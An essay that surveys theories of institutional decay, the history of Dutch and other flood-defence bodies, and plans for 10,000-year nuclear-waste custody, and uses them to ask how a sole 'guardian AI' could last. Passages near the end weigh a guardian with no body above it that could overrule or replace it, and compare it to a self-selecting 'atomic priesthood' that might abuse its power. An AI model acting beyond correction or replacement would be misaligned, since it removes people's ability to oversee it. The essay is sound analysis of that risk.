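In the second century BC, the Greek historian Polybius described a cycle in which descendants ruin each form of government their ancestors set up (*Histories*, Book 6). In his account, people obey a good king and let his children inherit the throne. The heirs have always had safety and plenty to eat, so they indulge themselves and demand privileges, and kingship turns into tyranny. The noblest citizens overthrow the tyrant and govern well, but their children have never known misfortune or equality and care only for money and pleasure. The people drive out these oligarchs and set up a democracy, which works while some citizens still remember the oligarchs. By the time the founders' grandchildren are in charge, people take freedom for granted, rich men buy support, and democracy turns into mob rule until a single master takes over again.

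Polybius compared internal decay to rust in iron and woodworm in timber, which destroy the material even if nothing outside harms it. He thought that external causes of decay followed no fixed rule, but that internal decay was regular enough for an observer to tell what stage a state had reached, though not how long the next stage would take. The best defence he knew was to combine kings, elders and people in one government so that each restrained the others, as Sparta had done.

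Polybius predicted that a state which had survived great dangers and then won uncontested supremacy would become extravagant, and that its citizens would compete too fiercely for office. This is an early version of the argument that rivals keep a state from decaying. His best evidence came later, from Rome. Rome destroyed its rival Carthage in 146 BC, political violence broke out in Rome in 133, and by 27 BC the Republic had given way to one-man rule.

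Athens fits the cycle less well. Its democracy lasted from 508 to 322 BC with two short interruptions, which is about six generations rather than three. Polybius set Athens aside, saying it had not grown in the normal way. *Polybius on the Roman Constitution* also raises a logical objection, which it credits to a scholar named Zancan. If each form of government turns into the next and the last leads back to the first, the cycle has no place for decline, because a state could go through it forever, losing one regime after another.

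The North African historian Ibn Khaldun described a similar process in *Empires have Their Natural Term*, an extract from his 14th-century work *The Muqaddimah*, and estimated how long it takes. Desert tribes have no walls or police, so they survive only if they have strong "group feeling", the solidarity that makes people fight for one another. This solidarity also lets them conquer richer, settled populations. The first generation of conquerors stays tough and shares its glory. In the second, one man takes the glory for himself and the rest grow used to obeying, though they remember how their parents lived. The third has forgotten desert life and needs others to defend it. Ibn Khaldun counts 40 years to a generation, so the dynasty lasts about 120 years, and the family loses its prestige in the fourth generation.

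*The Muqaddimah* also describes how rulers run short of money. Tax revenue is limited, but soldiers and officials get used to luxuries and need higher pay, so the ruler can afford fewer soldiers. Suppose revenue supports 10,000 soldiers at first and pay rises by a quarter each generation. After three generations, the same revenue supports only 5,120. Neighbours or subject tribes eventually notice the weakness and attack.

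The Almohads, a Berber dynasty, held Marrakesh from 1147 to 1269, almost exactly the 120 years in Ibn Khaldun's timetable. The dynasty before them held it for less than 80 years. But the Abbasid caliphs reigned in Baghdad for about 500 years, though others often held the real power, and the Ottoman family ruled for about 600. The figure of 120 years is also suspicious because Ibn Khaldun matched it to what physicians and astrologers considered the natural human lifespan. He did allow for exceptions. A worn-out dynasty could survive as long as nobody attacked it, so a conquest might come decades after the decay that made it possible. A ruler could also gain time by recruiting hardened outsiders, and Egypt was unusually peaceful because it had few tribal groups. The theory may therefore work best where settled states had tribes on their borders.

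Polybius and Ibn Khaldun both explain decay partly by the fact that people die and their successors have only heard about the danger the founders faced. Both also assume that comfort makes people selfish or weak, but they support this with many anecdotes and no real test.

### Leaders who become masters

Members can lose control of an institution while its founders are still alive. *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from Robert Michels's 1911 book *Political Parties*, explains how this happened in Europe's socialist parties despite their commitment to equality. Michels, a sociologist, was an active member of the German party, the SPD, from 1902 to 1907.

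Michels argues that organization leads to oligarchy. A party's ten thousand members can't meet to debate every decision, so they elect delegates. As the work grows more complicated, the full-time delegates learn law, finance and procedure that other members have no time to learn. Eventually the members can neither judge the delegates' work nor find anyone to replace them. The delegates stay in office for years, control the party press and decide who gets promoted.

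Members did try to restrain their leaders. Italian farm workers at first required four-fifths of the vote to elect a leader, and their negotiators needed written authority signed by every member. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot or in rotation. These methods fell out of use as the job came to require skill. Elections were also a weak check. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in Italy's parliament resigned after a dispute with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels concluded that rules made to restrain leaders gradually weaken, while the leaders do not.

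That conclusion is too sweeping for the evidence, which consists of well-chosen examples with no count of the organisations that stayed democratic. Even a critical article, Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), accepts that professional officials tend to dominate large parties, but there are exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, studies a North American printers' union in which two parties regularly replaced each other in office through elections. Printers knew a good deal about union business, so they could judge their officials. They were also well paid, so an official who lost an election could go back to printing without much hardship.

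Michels's theory depends little on leaders being selfish. He thought they did look after their own interests, but he considered the main cause to be that organisations can't do without expert leadership. The theory does require leaders to know more than members.

Oligarchy also doesn't usually kill an organisation. The SPD still exists, though in August 1914, after years of resolutions against war, its deputies voted to fund Germany's war effort. Fear of Russia and many other things influenced that vote, but it shows how far a party can depart from its declared purpose while its organisation stays intact.

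### Lobbies that build up in peacetime

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson observes that small groups with a lot to gain organise more easily than large ones, because each member of a large group can leave the work to others. Even small groups take time to organise, so the longer a society goes without invasion or revolution, the more lobbies it accumulates, each pushing for rules that favour its own members. Econlib, an economics reference site, gives the example of steel producers who win limits on imports. Everyone who uses steel pays more, other industries copy the tactic, and growth slows.

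Lobbies do so much damage because each one bears only a small share of the losses it causes. A group that earns 1% of the national income bears about 1% of any general loss. If a policy brings the group $1 million, it comes out ahead as long as the country as a whole loses less than $100 million. A group that earned a third of the national income would come out ahead only if the country lost less than $3 million. Olson therefore expected broad organisations, such as Sweden's national union federation, to do less harm than narrow ones.

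His best-known evidence is the rapid growth of Germany and Japan after 1945, when dictatorship, defeat and occupation had broken up many of their old interest groups. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that between 1950 and 1973 income per head grew by about 8% a year in Japan and 5% in Germany. In Britain, where the old groups had survived the war, it grew by about 2.4%.

Another explanation for those figures is that countries that start behind often grow quickly while they catch up. Germany and Japan had factories to rebuild and American technology to copy. The comparison can't separate this effect from the one Olson proposed. *Explaining the rain*, Heckelman's review of the book 25 years after it appeared, notes that it was one of the most cited works in economic history but that economic historians' opinions of it were decidedly mixed.

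Olson's theory also explains slow growth better than it explains endings. Britain was his main example of a country with too many lobbies, yet it has one of the oldest continuous governments. To explain how a sluggish economy ends a state, we'd have to add some shock that a richer state would have survived. The theory depends on people who gain by taking from society as a whole and have had enough peace to organise, not on anyone dying.

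### Complexity that costs more than it returns

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter proposed a kind of decay that could happen even if everyone were honest. *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) describes societies as solving problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, soldiers and rules, all of which take resources to maintain. People try the easy and effective solutions first, so later ones bring smaller benefits for the same resources. Eventually taxes are high, nothing is left in reserve, and some of the population would be better off if the system disappeared. A drought or invasion that the society could once have survived then causes collapse, which Tainter defines as a rapid loss of complexity.

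Suppose a government adds four layers of administration, each costing 100 units a year, and that they bring yearly benefits of 200, 83, 63 and 54. The first layer produces a surplus of 100. With all four in place, benefits and costs are both 400, leaving no surplus. A government might still add the later layers, because each one addresses a threat the government can't ignore.

Rome is Tainter's main case. Plunder paid for its conquests at first, but once the empire stopped expanding, it had to pay for its defence out of each year's harvest. Emperors covered part of the shortfall by debasing the main silver coin, which went from nearly pure under Augustus to less than 5% silver by about AD 270. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy, mostly to hold territory Rome already had.

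The eastern half of the empire had much the same institutions and lasted nearly a thousand years longer than the western half. Tainter attributes this to the east being richer and later simplifying its army and administration. He may be right, but nobody can measure complexity, or the return on it, well enough to say in advance which society has reached the dangerous point. A new source of energy or a better technology can also raise the returns again.

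Tainter's theory depends less on human nature than the others do. It requires a stream of new problems, solutions that take resources to maintain, and a habit of adding more solutions than anyone removes. Taxpayers who give up on the system can speed up its collapse, but the surplus would shrink even if they kept supporting it.

### Too many candidates for power

Peter Turchin argues that the greatest threat to a society often comes from people who narrowly failed to join its elite. In his theory, which builds on the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone, a surplus of workers lowers wages and makes employers richer, so the number of wealthy families rises. They and their children want positions of power, but the number of positions grows slowly. Those who miss out have education, money and a grievance, and some of them turn against the government and recruit the poor. By then the government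 is often short of money and can't buy off either group.

Turchin combines these pressures in an index of political stress by multiplying popular discontent, competition among elites and the state's financial distress. Doubling all three therefore makes the index eight times as high, while a low value for any one of them keeps it down. On this theory, poverty alone seldom brings down a government.

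China's civil service examinations offer some support. Hong Xiuquan failed them repeatedly before starting the Taiping Rebellion in 1850, which killed perhaps 20 million people. The population had roughly tripled since 1700, with no similar increase in government posts. Kemp also points to Chinese rebellions led by disappointed candidates, according to Wismayer's profile of him, *Humanity's Endgame*.

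But the great majority of candidates failed in peaceful decades too, so the presence of failed candidates in a revolt doesn't show that a surplus of them caused it. Turchin would need to show that their number rose beforehand, and few premodern societies left good enough records for that. A researcher who already knows that a civil war took place can nearly always find some frustrated nobles. Forecasts are a fairer test. In 2010 Turchin predicted a decade of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. The American riots and political violence of 2020 and 2021 fit this prediction, though it is only one forecast.

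The mechanism works only if people want rank and rank is scarce. Turchin thinks it works faster where powerful men have several wives, because elites multiply faster there. He thinks this is why the dynasties Ibn Khaldun described fell after about a century, while similar cycles in Europe took two or three centuries.

### Inequality and extraction

Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) combines several of these ideas. A "Goliath" is a society built on dominance hierarchies, rankings that people enforce with violence. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp names three conditions that produce one: resources that are easy to see, steal and store; weapons that a small group can monopolise; and land that is hard to leave. Grain meets the first condition. New Guinea's farmers grew bananas, yams and taro, which don't keep nearly as long, and never formed a state.

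Once a Goliath exists, people who hold one kind of power use it to gain others. Wealth, for example, pays for soldiers, office and influence over what people hear. Children can also inherit wealth such as grain, unlike a shaman's prestige, so inequality grows. Rivals for status spend more on monuments and wars, and extract more from everyone else to pay for them. The rulers also make worse decisions because they are preoccupied with keeping power. The society becomes fragile and eventually collapses after a revolt or a change in the climate.

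Wismayer describes one of Kemp's main examples, Çatalhöyük, a large settlement that arose in what is now Turkey about 9,000 years ago. For around a thousand years its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then the houses began to differ in size, and economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries. The site was empty a few centuries later.

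Kemp makes a very strong claim from such cases. The Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of one of his talks, says rising inequality was behind every major collapse, ancient and modern. But nearly all states were unequal, even in their strongest centuries, so we can't tell from inequality alone which would fall or when. The archaeological signs of inequality, such as large houses, rich graves and great monuments, are also signs of prosperity, and a society has to prosper before it can decline. To test the claim, we would have to count how often inequality rose and no collapse followed. That would be hard because 99.99% of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from the historical record, a gap Kemp is aware of, according to Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026).

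The psychology behind the theory has mixed support. Kemp cites experiments in which people in high positions showed less empathy and cheated more. He also told The Great Simplification that psychopaths make up about 1% of the general population but 3% to 25% of people in places like boardrooms and parliaments. He called the studies of psychopathy murky, and the wide range of estimates supports that description.

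Kemp doesn't think the desire for status has to end in domination. Among some hunters of the Kalahari, people mock a man who brings home a large animal to keep him from becoming proud. Foraging groups have also expelled bullies and, as a last resort, killed them. The theory depends on both people who want to dominate and a society in which the others can no longer stop them.

### Do old organisations die more often than young ones?

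Rome had ambitious politicians, rising costs and great inequality, so it fits most of these theories and we can't use it to choose among them. Organisational ecologists are more systematic. They study populations of organisations much as biologists study populations of animals, and they try to trace every organisation of one type in one place, including those that failed early.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that young organisations die more often than old ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if organisations generally decayed from within. He called the inexperience and lack of connections that hold back new organisations the "liability of newness". In 1983, John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan found that death rates fell with age among American labour unions, newspapers and semiconductor firms.

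Later work found that size explained much of this. Young organisations are usually small, and small ones die more often. Suppose small organisations have an 8% risk of dying each year when young and 10% when old, while large ones have a 2% risk when young and 3% when old. Age then raises the risk at either size. But if 90% of young organisations are small and only 20% of old ones are, the average risk is 7.4% for the young and 4.4% for the old, so ageing appears to make organisations safer.

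David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan (1994) studied New York City's credit unions from 1914 to 1990, taking size into account, and found that the old and small ones were the most likely to fail. Accumulated rules and habits could explain this, but so could a failure to keep up with a changing world. Only the first is strictly decay from within, and we can't tell from failure rates alone which was the cause.

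Reform can also endanger an institution. Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that organisations survive by being reliable, and that the routines which make them reliable also make them hard to change. An organisation that changes its core features loses some of the benefit of its age and again faces the risks of being new. This may not apply to every institution, since constitutions seem to last longer when they are easy to amend. The listed companies in the study by Daepp and colleagues had roughly the same risk of disappearing at every age. This research has not established a general law of organisational ageing.

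### What each theory needs

The table shows which conditions each theory relies on. "Essential" means the process would stop without the condition, "helps" means the condition makes it faster or worse, and a dash means the condition plays little part. Group politics covers any struggle in which people organise to gain or keep power. Loss of feedback from danger means people no longer face the threats that taught their predecessors to be careful. Some of the entries are open to argument. For instance, the table lists private interests as "helps" for Michels's theory because he thought the need for experts would produce oligarchy even without such interests.

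| Theory | Death and succession | Private interests | Group politics | Growing complexity | Loss of feedback from danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polybius: heirs who never knew the danger | Essential | Essential | Helps | – | Essential |
| Ibn Khaldun: loss of group feeling | Essential | Helps | Essential | – | Essential |
| Michels: leaders become masters | – | Helps | Essential | Essential | – |
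| Olson: lobbies accumulate | – | Essential | Essential | – | Helps |
| Tainter: falling returns on complexity | – | – | Helps | Essential | – |
| Turchin: too many candidates for power | Helps | Essential | Essential | – | – |
| Kemp: inequality and extraction | Helps | Essential | Essential | – | – |
| Organisational ecology: rules and habits pile up | – | Helps | Helps | Essential | – |

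## What do centuries-old flood-defence bodies show?

Polybius and Ibn Khaldun thought that institutions decay once they are run by people who never faced the danger their founders knew. Flood-defence bodies are a good test of this. They also resemble a guardian AI more closely than empires do, because each exists to prevent one kind of disaster. Some have lasted more than 700 years, but several failed badly in that time, and protection usually continued only because a government above them stepped in.

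### How the Dutch water boards worked

More than half of the Netherlands would be under water without good water management, according to *The Dutch water authority model* (Havekes, Koster and colleagues, 2017), a booklet from the national association of water boards. These boards are public bodies, separate from the towns and provinces, that look after most of the country's flood defences. Originally, landowners and tenants built and repaired the dikes, and feudal officials supervised them. *Between arguments, interests and expertise* (Mostert, 2016) dates the first specialised boards, which could make rules and judge offenders, to the twelfth century.

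Rijnland, the water board for the area around Leiden, usually counts as the oldest, dated to 1255. According to Oud Leiden's *Hoogheemraadschap Rijnland*, Count Willem II of Holland promised that year not to interfere in water works there without the consent of the heemraden, the local men who ran them. Flevolands Geheugen's *The Water Authorities of the Netherlands* infers from this promise that the board already existed, so the date gives its minimum age rather than its founding.

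A later count, Floris V, granted a charter that let Rijnland's residents dam the river Spaarne. According to Oud Leiden's *Jan van Hout*, the charter required a yearly inspection by the heemraden (board members) and the dike-reeve, who was the count's bailiff. The heemraden chose their own successors, and the count swore them in. The count therefore had an official at every inspection but couldn't easily fill the board with his friends.

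Boards commonly fined an owner who neglected his dike and had the work done at his expense. Under a custom known along much of the North Sea coast, an owner who could no longer maintain his stretch of dike stuck a spade in it and gave up his land, and whoever pulled out the spade took on both the land and the duty to maintain the stretch. Boards could also punish whole communities. Oud Leiden records that Hogeveen had long refused its share of Rijnland's common works, and that by 1449 it faced a threat to dam off its drainage.

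At first people owed the boards labour. The Rijnland board had a land tax by 1388, and from the fifteenth century boards increasingly did the maintenance themselves and paid for it out of taxes. The Dutch sum up the principle as "interest, pay, say": people with a stake in the dikes pay for them and help to run them. *Dutch Regional Water Authorities* (Havekes and Van Dam, 2022) describes boards of large landowners that filled their own vacancies without elections until at least 1795, so Havekes and colleagues are being generous when they call the boards the country's oldest form of democratic government.

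New rulers mostly left the boards in place. When Duke Aelbrecht of Bavaria governed Holland, he confirmed all of Rijnland's earlier privileges in 1361, according to Oud Leiden. The county later passed to the dukes of Burgundy, the Habsburgs and the Dutch Republic. In 1795, when French troops helped to overthrow the Republic, the new regime dissolved all administrative bodies, but the water boards survived. Havekes and Van Dam explain that water management seemed too important to leave unattended. A ruler who shut down the boards would have risked flooding the land he taxed, and the boards had no army that could threaten him.

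### The floods of 1421 and 1953

Not every board survived. In November 1421 a storm surge broke the dikes of the Grote Waard, a large polder (an area that dikes and drainage keep dry) near Dordrecht with its own dike-reeve and heemraden. Historians blame poor maintenance during a civil war in Holland, and peat digging near the dikes to extract salt. Another flood in 1424 ruined the repairs. The board disappeared with its polder, and much of the area is now a wetland called the Biesbosch.

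The flood of 1953 struck land protected by water boards with centuries of experience. On the night of 31 January, a storm raised the North Sea to record levels and broke dikes at about 150 places in the south-west of the Netherlands, killing 1,836 people. Mostert puts the flooded area at 136,000 hectares, while Havekes and Van Dam put it at 175,000.

The dikes were too low, and some sluices didn't close properly. Warnings also failed to get through. Some officials had no connection to the alarm service, others were out at parties, and the national broadcaster went off the air on Saturday night to observe Sunday rest.

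The boards were also too small for the job. Zeeland province alone had more than 300. Over the centuries the land had sunk and storm surges had risen, so the dikes had to be bigger, but many boards still relied on the taxes of a few farms. Polders further inland often paid nothing towards the sea dikes that protected them. According to Mostert, people resisted sharing the cost more evenly partly because lightly taxed land sold for more, so its owners would have lost money if taxes had become equal. Some board members also enjoyed the status of the post and took a proposal to abolish their board as criticism.

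Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national water agency, concluded in the late 1930s that many dikes were too low, and he later wrote under the name "Dr Cassandra". Havekes and Van Dam say that the ministry had several reports proposing improvements, but the proposals lacked political support. The warning therefore came from outside the boards, and the national government had the means to act on it but did not do so in time.

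After the flood, the government took charge of repairing the dikes because neither the boards nor the provinces had enough technical staff, and the boards had no money. It also argued that a national disaster called for national funding. Some members of parliament fairly objected that many of the state's own dikes had failed too, but the boards could not have paid for the Delta Works, the huge dams across the sea inlets that parliament approved in 1958. By 1960 landowners often owed 30% to 50% of their land's rental value in water taxes. The government planned to charge inland boards a quarter of what the new dams saved them, but later dropped the charge because few boards could afford it.

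The flood also weakened resistance to mergers. Mostert counts about 2,670 boards in 1953, 800 in 1974, 153 in 1988 and 63 in 1999. The association's booklet and *Overzicht populatie waterschappen* (2020), from the national statistics office CBS, both give 21 for 2017. If we count each net loss as a death, boards disappeared at about 7.6% a year between 1953 and 2017. That is a half-life of nine years, shorter than the 12 years for listed companies. But a merger usually put the same dikes under a larger and better-funded board, so the mergers strengthened flood protection.

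### The water boards today

The Netherlands still had 21 water boards in September 2026, according to Skipr's *Waterschappen in opstand tegen EU-plan voor gewasbeschermingsmiddelen* (2026), and voters will elect new members in 2027. The boards have survived several attempts to get rid of them. Before the 2010 election, most parties wanted to abolish or at least reconsider them, and in 2012 a new government planned to merge them into larger regions and remove them from the constitution.

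The boards survived only partly because they are useful. Mostert notes that farmers pay 6% of the boards' taxes but are guaranteed 12% of the seats, and that people with ties to the boards sit on many of the committees that advise on the boards' future. This resembles the lobbying that Olson blamed for economic decline, although here it has helped preserve bodies that do necessary work.

The boards' main task is behind schedule. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2026), a letter from the minister to parliament, reports that after ten years of work, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres of dike that need strengthening meet the legal standard. The deadline for the rest is 2050, so the boards and the state must strengthen nearly 50 kilometres a year, up from about 23. Costs are rising faster than inflation.

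The boards also have to rebuild 56 sewage plants over the next twelve years for €22 billion, and Van den Dikkenberg (2026), in *Waterschappen willen miljarden investeren*, doubts that they can spend the money in time. The sea is also rising, and in September 2026 the official who oversees national flood planning told the cabinet that continuing on the present course was not an option. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) adds that preparations to replace some of the existing barriers must start now.

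### Venice, Romney Marsh and New Orleans

Venice founded a water magistracy, later called the Magistrato alle Acque, in 1501. The Venetians diverted whole rivers to stop silt from filling the lagoon that protected their city. The office ended with the Venetian Republic in 1797 and Italy re-created it in 1907, so it did not last continuously for 513 years, as is sometimes said. Its last big task was supervising construction of movable barriers at the lagoon's inlets, for which a single consortium had the contract without competitive bidding. In June 2014 police arrested 35 people in a corruption case, including two former heads of the Magistrato, whom prosecutors accused of taking money from the consortium. The government abolished the office that month and gave its work to another branch of the public works ministry. The barriers first held back a high tide in 2020.

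Romney Marsh, on the south coast of England, had a milder ending. By 1252 King Henry III had recognised the right of 24 local jurats to make their neighbours repair the sea walls, and English kings later used the marsh's customs as a model for other areas. Landowners paid a tax called a scot. In the twentieth century, larger public authorities took over drainage and sea defence from the governing body, the Lords of the Level. The Lords still meet, mostly as a ceremony, so in one sense the organisation has lasted more than 750 years.

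The levee boards of New Orleans were much younger; Louisiana created the main one in 1890. After a hurricane in 1965, Congress made the US Army Corps of Engineers responsible for designing and building the city's hurricane defences, while the local boards maintained them. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city. A Senate inquiry criticised the boards' inspections as superficial and their attention as divided. The main board also ran an airport and marinas. But some of the worst flooding came from canal walls that the Corps had designed badly, which gave way before the water reached the level they were supposed to withstand. A more careful levee board might not have found the fault. The state later put the boards under two regional authorities and reserved seats for engineers and other experts.

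### Do Ostrom's principles explain who lasted?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for centuries without ruining them, and compared them with others that had failed. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight features of the successful ones. Mostert notes that Dutch scholars have since used her work to defend the water boards. The table shows how the eight features apply to the boards and to a guardian AI with nobody above it.

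| Principle | Dutch water boards | Sole guardian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Polders and drainage basins | The whole world |
| Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | Mostly, though many inland polders paid nothing | Difficult, because everyone benefits whether they pay or not |
| People affected can help change the rules | For centuries, mainly large landowners | Only if the design allows it |
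| Inspectors answer to the users | Yearly inspections by local men | Users may be unable to judge the work |
| Penalties start small and increase | Fines, then loss of land | Possible against people, but hardly against the guardian |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | The boards' own courts until 1841 | Possible |
| Government recognises the right to organise | Charters, later the constitution | No government above it |
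| Small bodies work within larger ones | Polder boards, regional boards, provinces, state | No larger body |

The boards of 1953 met most of these conditions and still had dikes that were too low. Ostrom's principles cover how neighbours can share the work of maintaining a dike and punish those who shirk, but not how high the dike should be.

A farmer living behind a dike has good reason to pay for it and to notice when it leaks. In Venice and New Orleans, national governments paid for most of the big modern works, and contractors or federal engineers had much of the control. Both cases fit the idea that protection suffers when the people spending the money are not the ones at risk. But local payment seems to work only while the danger is small enough for local people to handle. The farmers of Zeeland were in great danger and still couldn't afford adequate dikes.

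Officials are more likely to keep a flood defence in order if they often see small floods test it. If the chance of a serious flood is one in five each year, someone who works on the dikes for 40 years is almost certain to see one. If it is one in 100, they have a 67% chance of never seeing one, and if it is one in 1,000, a 96% chance. Memory of a disaster may also keep people involved. In the 2008 water board elections, turnout was about 23% nationally, and it exceeded 30% only in Zeeland, the province hit hardest by the 1953 flood. But Zeeland differs from other provinces in many ways, so the flood may not explain its higher turnout.

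Small floods can also mislead people. Havekes and Van Dam note that those in the south-west were so used to storm surges that they found it hard to tell when one would be really dangerous. Frequent floods are good at exposing neglect, but a dike that holds through ordinary storms every winter may still have a design too weak for the worst storm in a century.

The Dutch now rely partly on calculation instead. The law sets a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of dike, and officials review these limits every twelve years. For two stretches along the river Waal, the minister plans to change the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000. Nobody could learn from experience whether a dike meets either standard. This system has kept flood defences funded for decades without another disaster like the one in 1953, which counts against Polybius's idea that people must have lived through the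 danger. But the Dutch have had some reminders. River floods came close to disaster in 1993 and 1995, and in 1995 about 250,000 people had to leave their homes.

**A narrow mandate.** New Orleans fits the theory that a guardian should have only one job. The Dutch boards fit it less well, because they took on sewage treatment from 1950 and became stronger. The cost of the new plants encouraged mergers, and the new task brought in more taxpayers. The Magistrato alle Acque had a fairly narrow mandate and still ended in a corruption scandal. It may matter more whether extra work supports the main task, as sewage treatment did for the Dutch, or distracts from it, as an airport probably did in New Orleans.

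**A state could rescue or replace each body.** In all four places, a higher government eventually took over work from the guardians, reorganised them or abolished them. This best explains why protection outlasted so many of the bodies that provided it. Higher governments did not prevent the disasters, however. The Dutch government failed to act on its own engineers' warnings, and in New Orleans the higher authority had itself designed the faulty walls.

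### What a sole guardian would lack

A guardian AI could have a narrow mandate, but the other three conditions would be much harder to meet. People everywhere would be in danger, but they would have little power over the guardian if it didn't depend on their taxes. It also couldn't exclude those who refused to cooperate. Rijnland could threaten to cut off one community's drainage, but a guardian could hardly leave one country open to a pandemic without endangering the rest.

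An AI guardian would also get little feedback, because there are no harmless versions of engineered pandemics or nuclear wars that happen every year. It could run drills and study near misses, but it would have to imagine the right catastrophe. Dutch engineers also calculate floods that nobody has seen, but they can check their models against thousands of ordinary storms.

The state above the water boards would be the hardest thing to replace. When the Grote Waard flooded, other boards still had their dikes, and when Zeeland's boards failed in 1953, the rest of the country could pay for the repairs. A sole guardian would have no neighbour to learn from and nobody to take over its work. People could keep a separate body strong enough to overrule or replace it, but then the guardian would no longer be a singleton.

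## What did nuclear-waste planners conclude about custody for 10,000 years?

Nuclear waste is the one case in which governments have had to decide in law how long they can rely on an institution. US regulators decided they could rely on the people who guard a disposal site for 100 years, though their safety standard for the waste covers 10,000. Finland, Sweden and several other countries plan to bury their spent fuel so deep that nobody will need to guard it. Some critics call this a mistake because nobody would be there to fix what goes wrong.

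### Weinberg's bargain

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, raised the problem in *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy*, a 1972 article in *Science*. He wrote that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered almost unlimited energy and in return required "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to (quoted in the pro-nuclear blog Nuclear Green, 2010).

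Weinberg thought nuclear waste would be manageable as long as intelligent people were always around to deal with surprises, so he was not arguing against nuclear power. He thought even a sealed salt mine might need a little watching, to stop later generations from drilling into it. He borrowed a comparison to farming from another physicist, Eugene Wigner. Farming had also committed people to permanent upkeep, because a population too large to live by hunting had to keep tilling the land and teaching its children how. Farming is more than 10,000 years old, so this precedent, unlike most, is long enough, but no single institution had to keep farming going. When a kingdom collapsed, its farmers usually went on farming, and if they didn't, farmers elsewhere still knew how.

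Later in the 1970s, Weinberg's *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* proposed confining American nuclear power to about 100 isolated sites with a permanent staff of perhaps 200,000. He hoped isolation would give the staff a sense of professional commitment, as he thought it had at Oak Ridge. It would also limit the heavy security to a small area. His *Beyond the Technological Fix* presents such sites as a possible first step towards a permanent institution.

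He also showed how small risks add up across a large system. A one-in-20,000 chance of a meltdown each year may satisfy someone who runs a single reactor, but 10,000 reactors with that risk would have a meltdown every two years on average. The same arithmetic applies to custody. If each of 100 sites had a 0.1% chance a year of losing its guards, one site would lose them about every ten years.

### A message for 300 generations

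In 1981 the engineering firm Bechtel hired Thomas Sebeok, a specialist in semiotics (the study of signs), to advise a US task force on keeping people out of future waste repositories. According to Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025), Bechtel commissioned his 1984 report, *Communication Measures to Bridge Ten Millennia*, for the government's Office of Nuclear Waste Isolation. Sebeok had already published a version of his advice in *Pandora's Box* (1982).

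Ten thousand years is about 300 generations. The oldest clay tablets with writing date from around 3000 BC, so writing is only about half that old. English speakers today can partly follow Middle English but can't read Old English without studying it. Sebeok expected all languages, gestures and emblems to change in this way. A ring made with thumb and forefinger means "OK" to Americans, "money" in Japan and "worthless" in the south of France.

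Pictures depend less on convention, but they can still mislead. Sebeok reproduces a drawing of a crowd that could be either fighting or dancing. The semioticians Fabbri and Bastide (1984), in *Living detectors and complementary signs*, add that a reader may read a series of pictures in the wrong order. If a strip shows a healthy man digging and then falling ill, someone who reads it backwards would see digging as a cure. Sebeok's answer was to use words, pictures, emblems and physical samples together, and perhaps a lasting stench, so that a visitor who missed one warning might understand another.

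Even so, he concluded that no message written now could be sure of reaching people 10,000 years away. He proposed a relay instead. The warning at the site would address only the next three generations, in modern English and familiar pictures. A second message would ask people to rewrite the warning in about 250 years, in whatever form then worked best, and to pass on the same request. (Three generations is only about 100 years at Sebeok's own rate, so the first warning would have to outlast its intended readers.)

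Rewriting the message every 250 years means 39 renewals in 10,000 years. The chance that the relay lasts that long depends heavily on whether people can recover from a missed renewal. The table assumes that each renewal succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance that each renewal succeeds | Relay holds if one miss breaks it | Relay holds if only two misses in a row break it |
|---|---|---|
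| 99% | 68% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 14% | 91% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 70% |

The last column is realistic if people can still read a text after 500 years. They often can. Modern readers can follow William Tyndale's English New Testament of 1526, though parts of it are difficult. It is less realistic to assume that each renewal succeeds or fails independently, because a war or collapse that prevented one might well prevent the next. A guardian AI could copy its own instructions exactly, but somebody would still have to keep translating them for people.

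### The atomic priesthood

Sebeok knew that later generations might ignore the request, so he wanted a body to enforce it, which he called an "atomic priesthood". Weinberg had already used a similar phrase, and The New York Sun's *Alvin Weinberg, 91, Directed Oak Ridge Lab* lists "nuclear priesthood" among his best-known expressions. Sebeok said the term was just a colourful name for a committee of physicists, linguists, anthropologists, radiation doctors and others. The committee would choose its own new members and be independent of government.

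Only the priesthood would know the truth about the sites. Everyone else would get what Sebeok called a "false trail", a legend retold in a yearly ritual to make people avoid the sites out of superstition. If people neglected their duty to renew the warnings, the priesthood could appeal to law or morality, or hint at supernatural punishment. The obvious model is the Catholic Church, which has handed down a text and a hierarchy for most of 2,000 years.

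Fabbri and Bastide considered leaving the secret to an elite, without mentioning Sebeok. They accepted that this might preserve the memory, since people tend to hold on to knowledge that sets them above others. But the elite might become megalomaniacs, or use their knowledge of the sites to terrorise everyone else whenever somebody questioned their authority. Sebeok wanted the priesthood to be independent so that passing governments could not interfere with it. But then nobody could dismiss it either, whereas the monks of Engelberg at least managed to shorten the rule of their bad abbots. A guardian AI that understood dangers its subjects couldn't assess would be in much the same position as this priesthood, with far more power.

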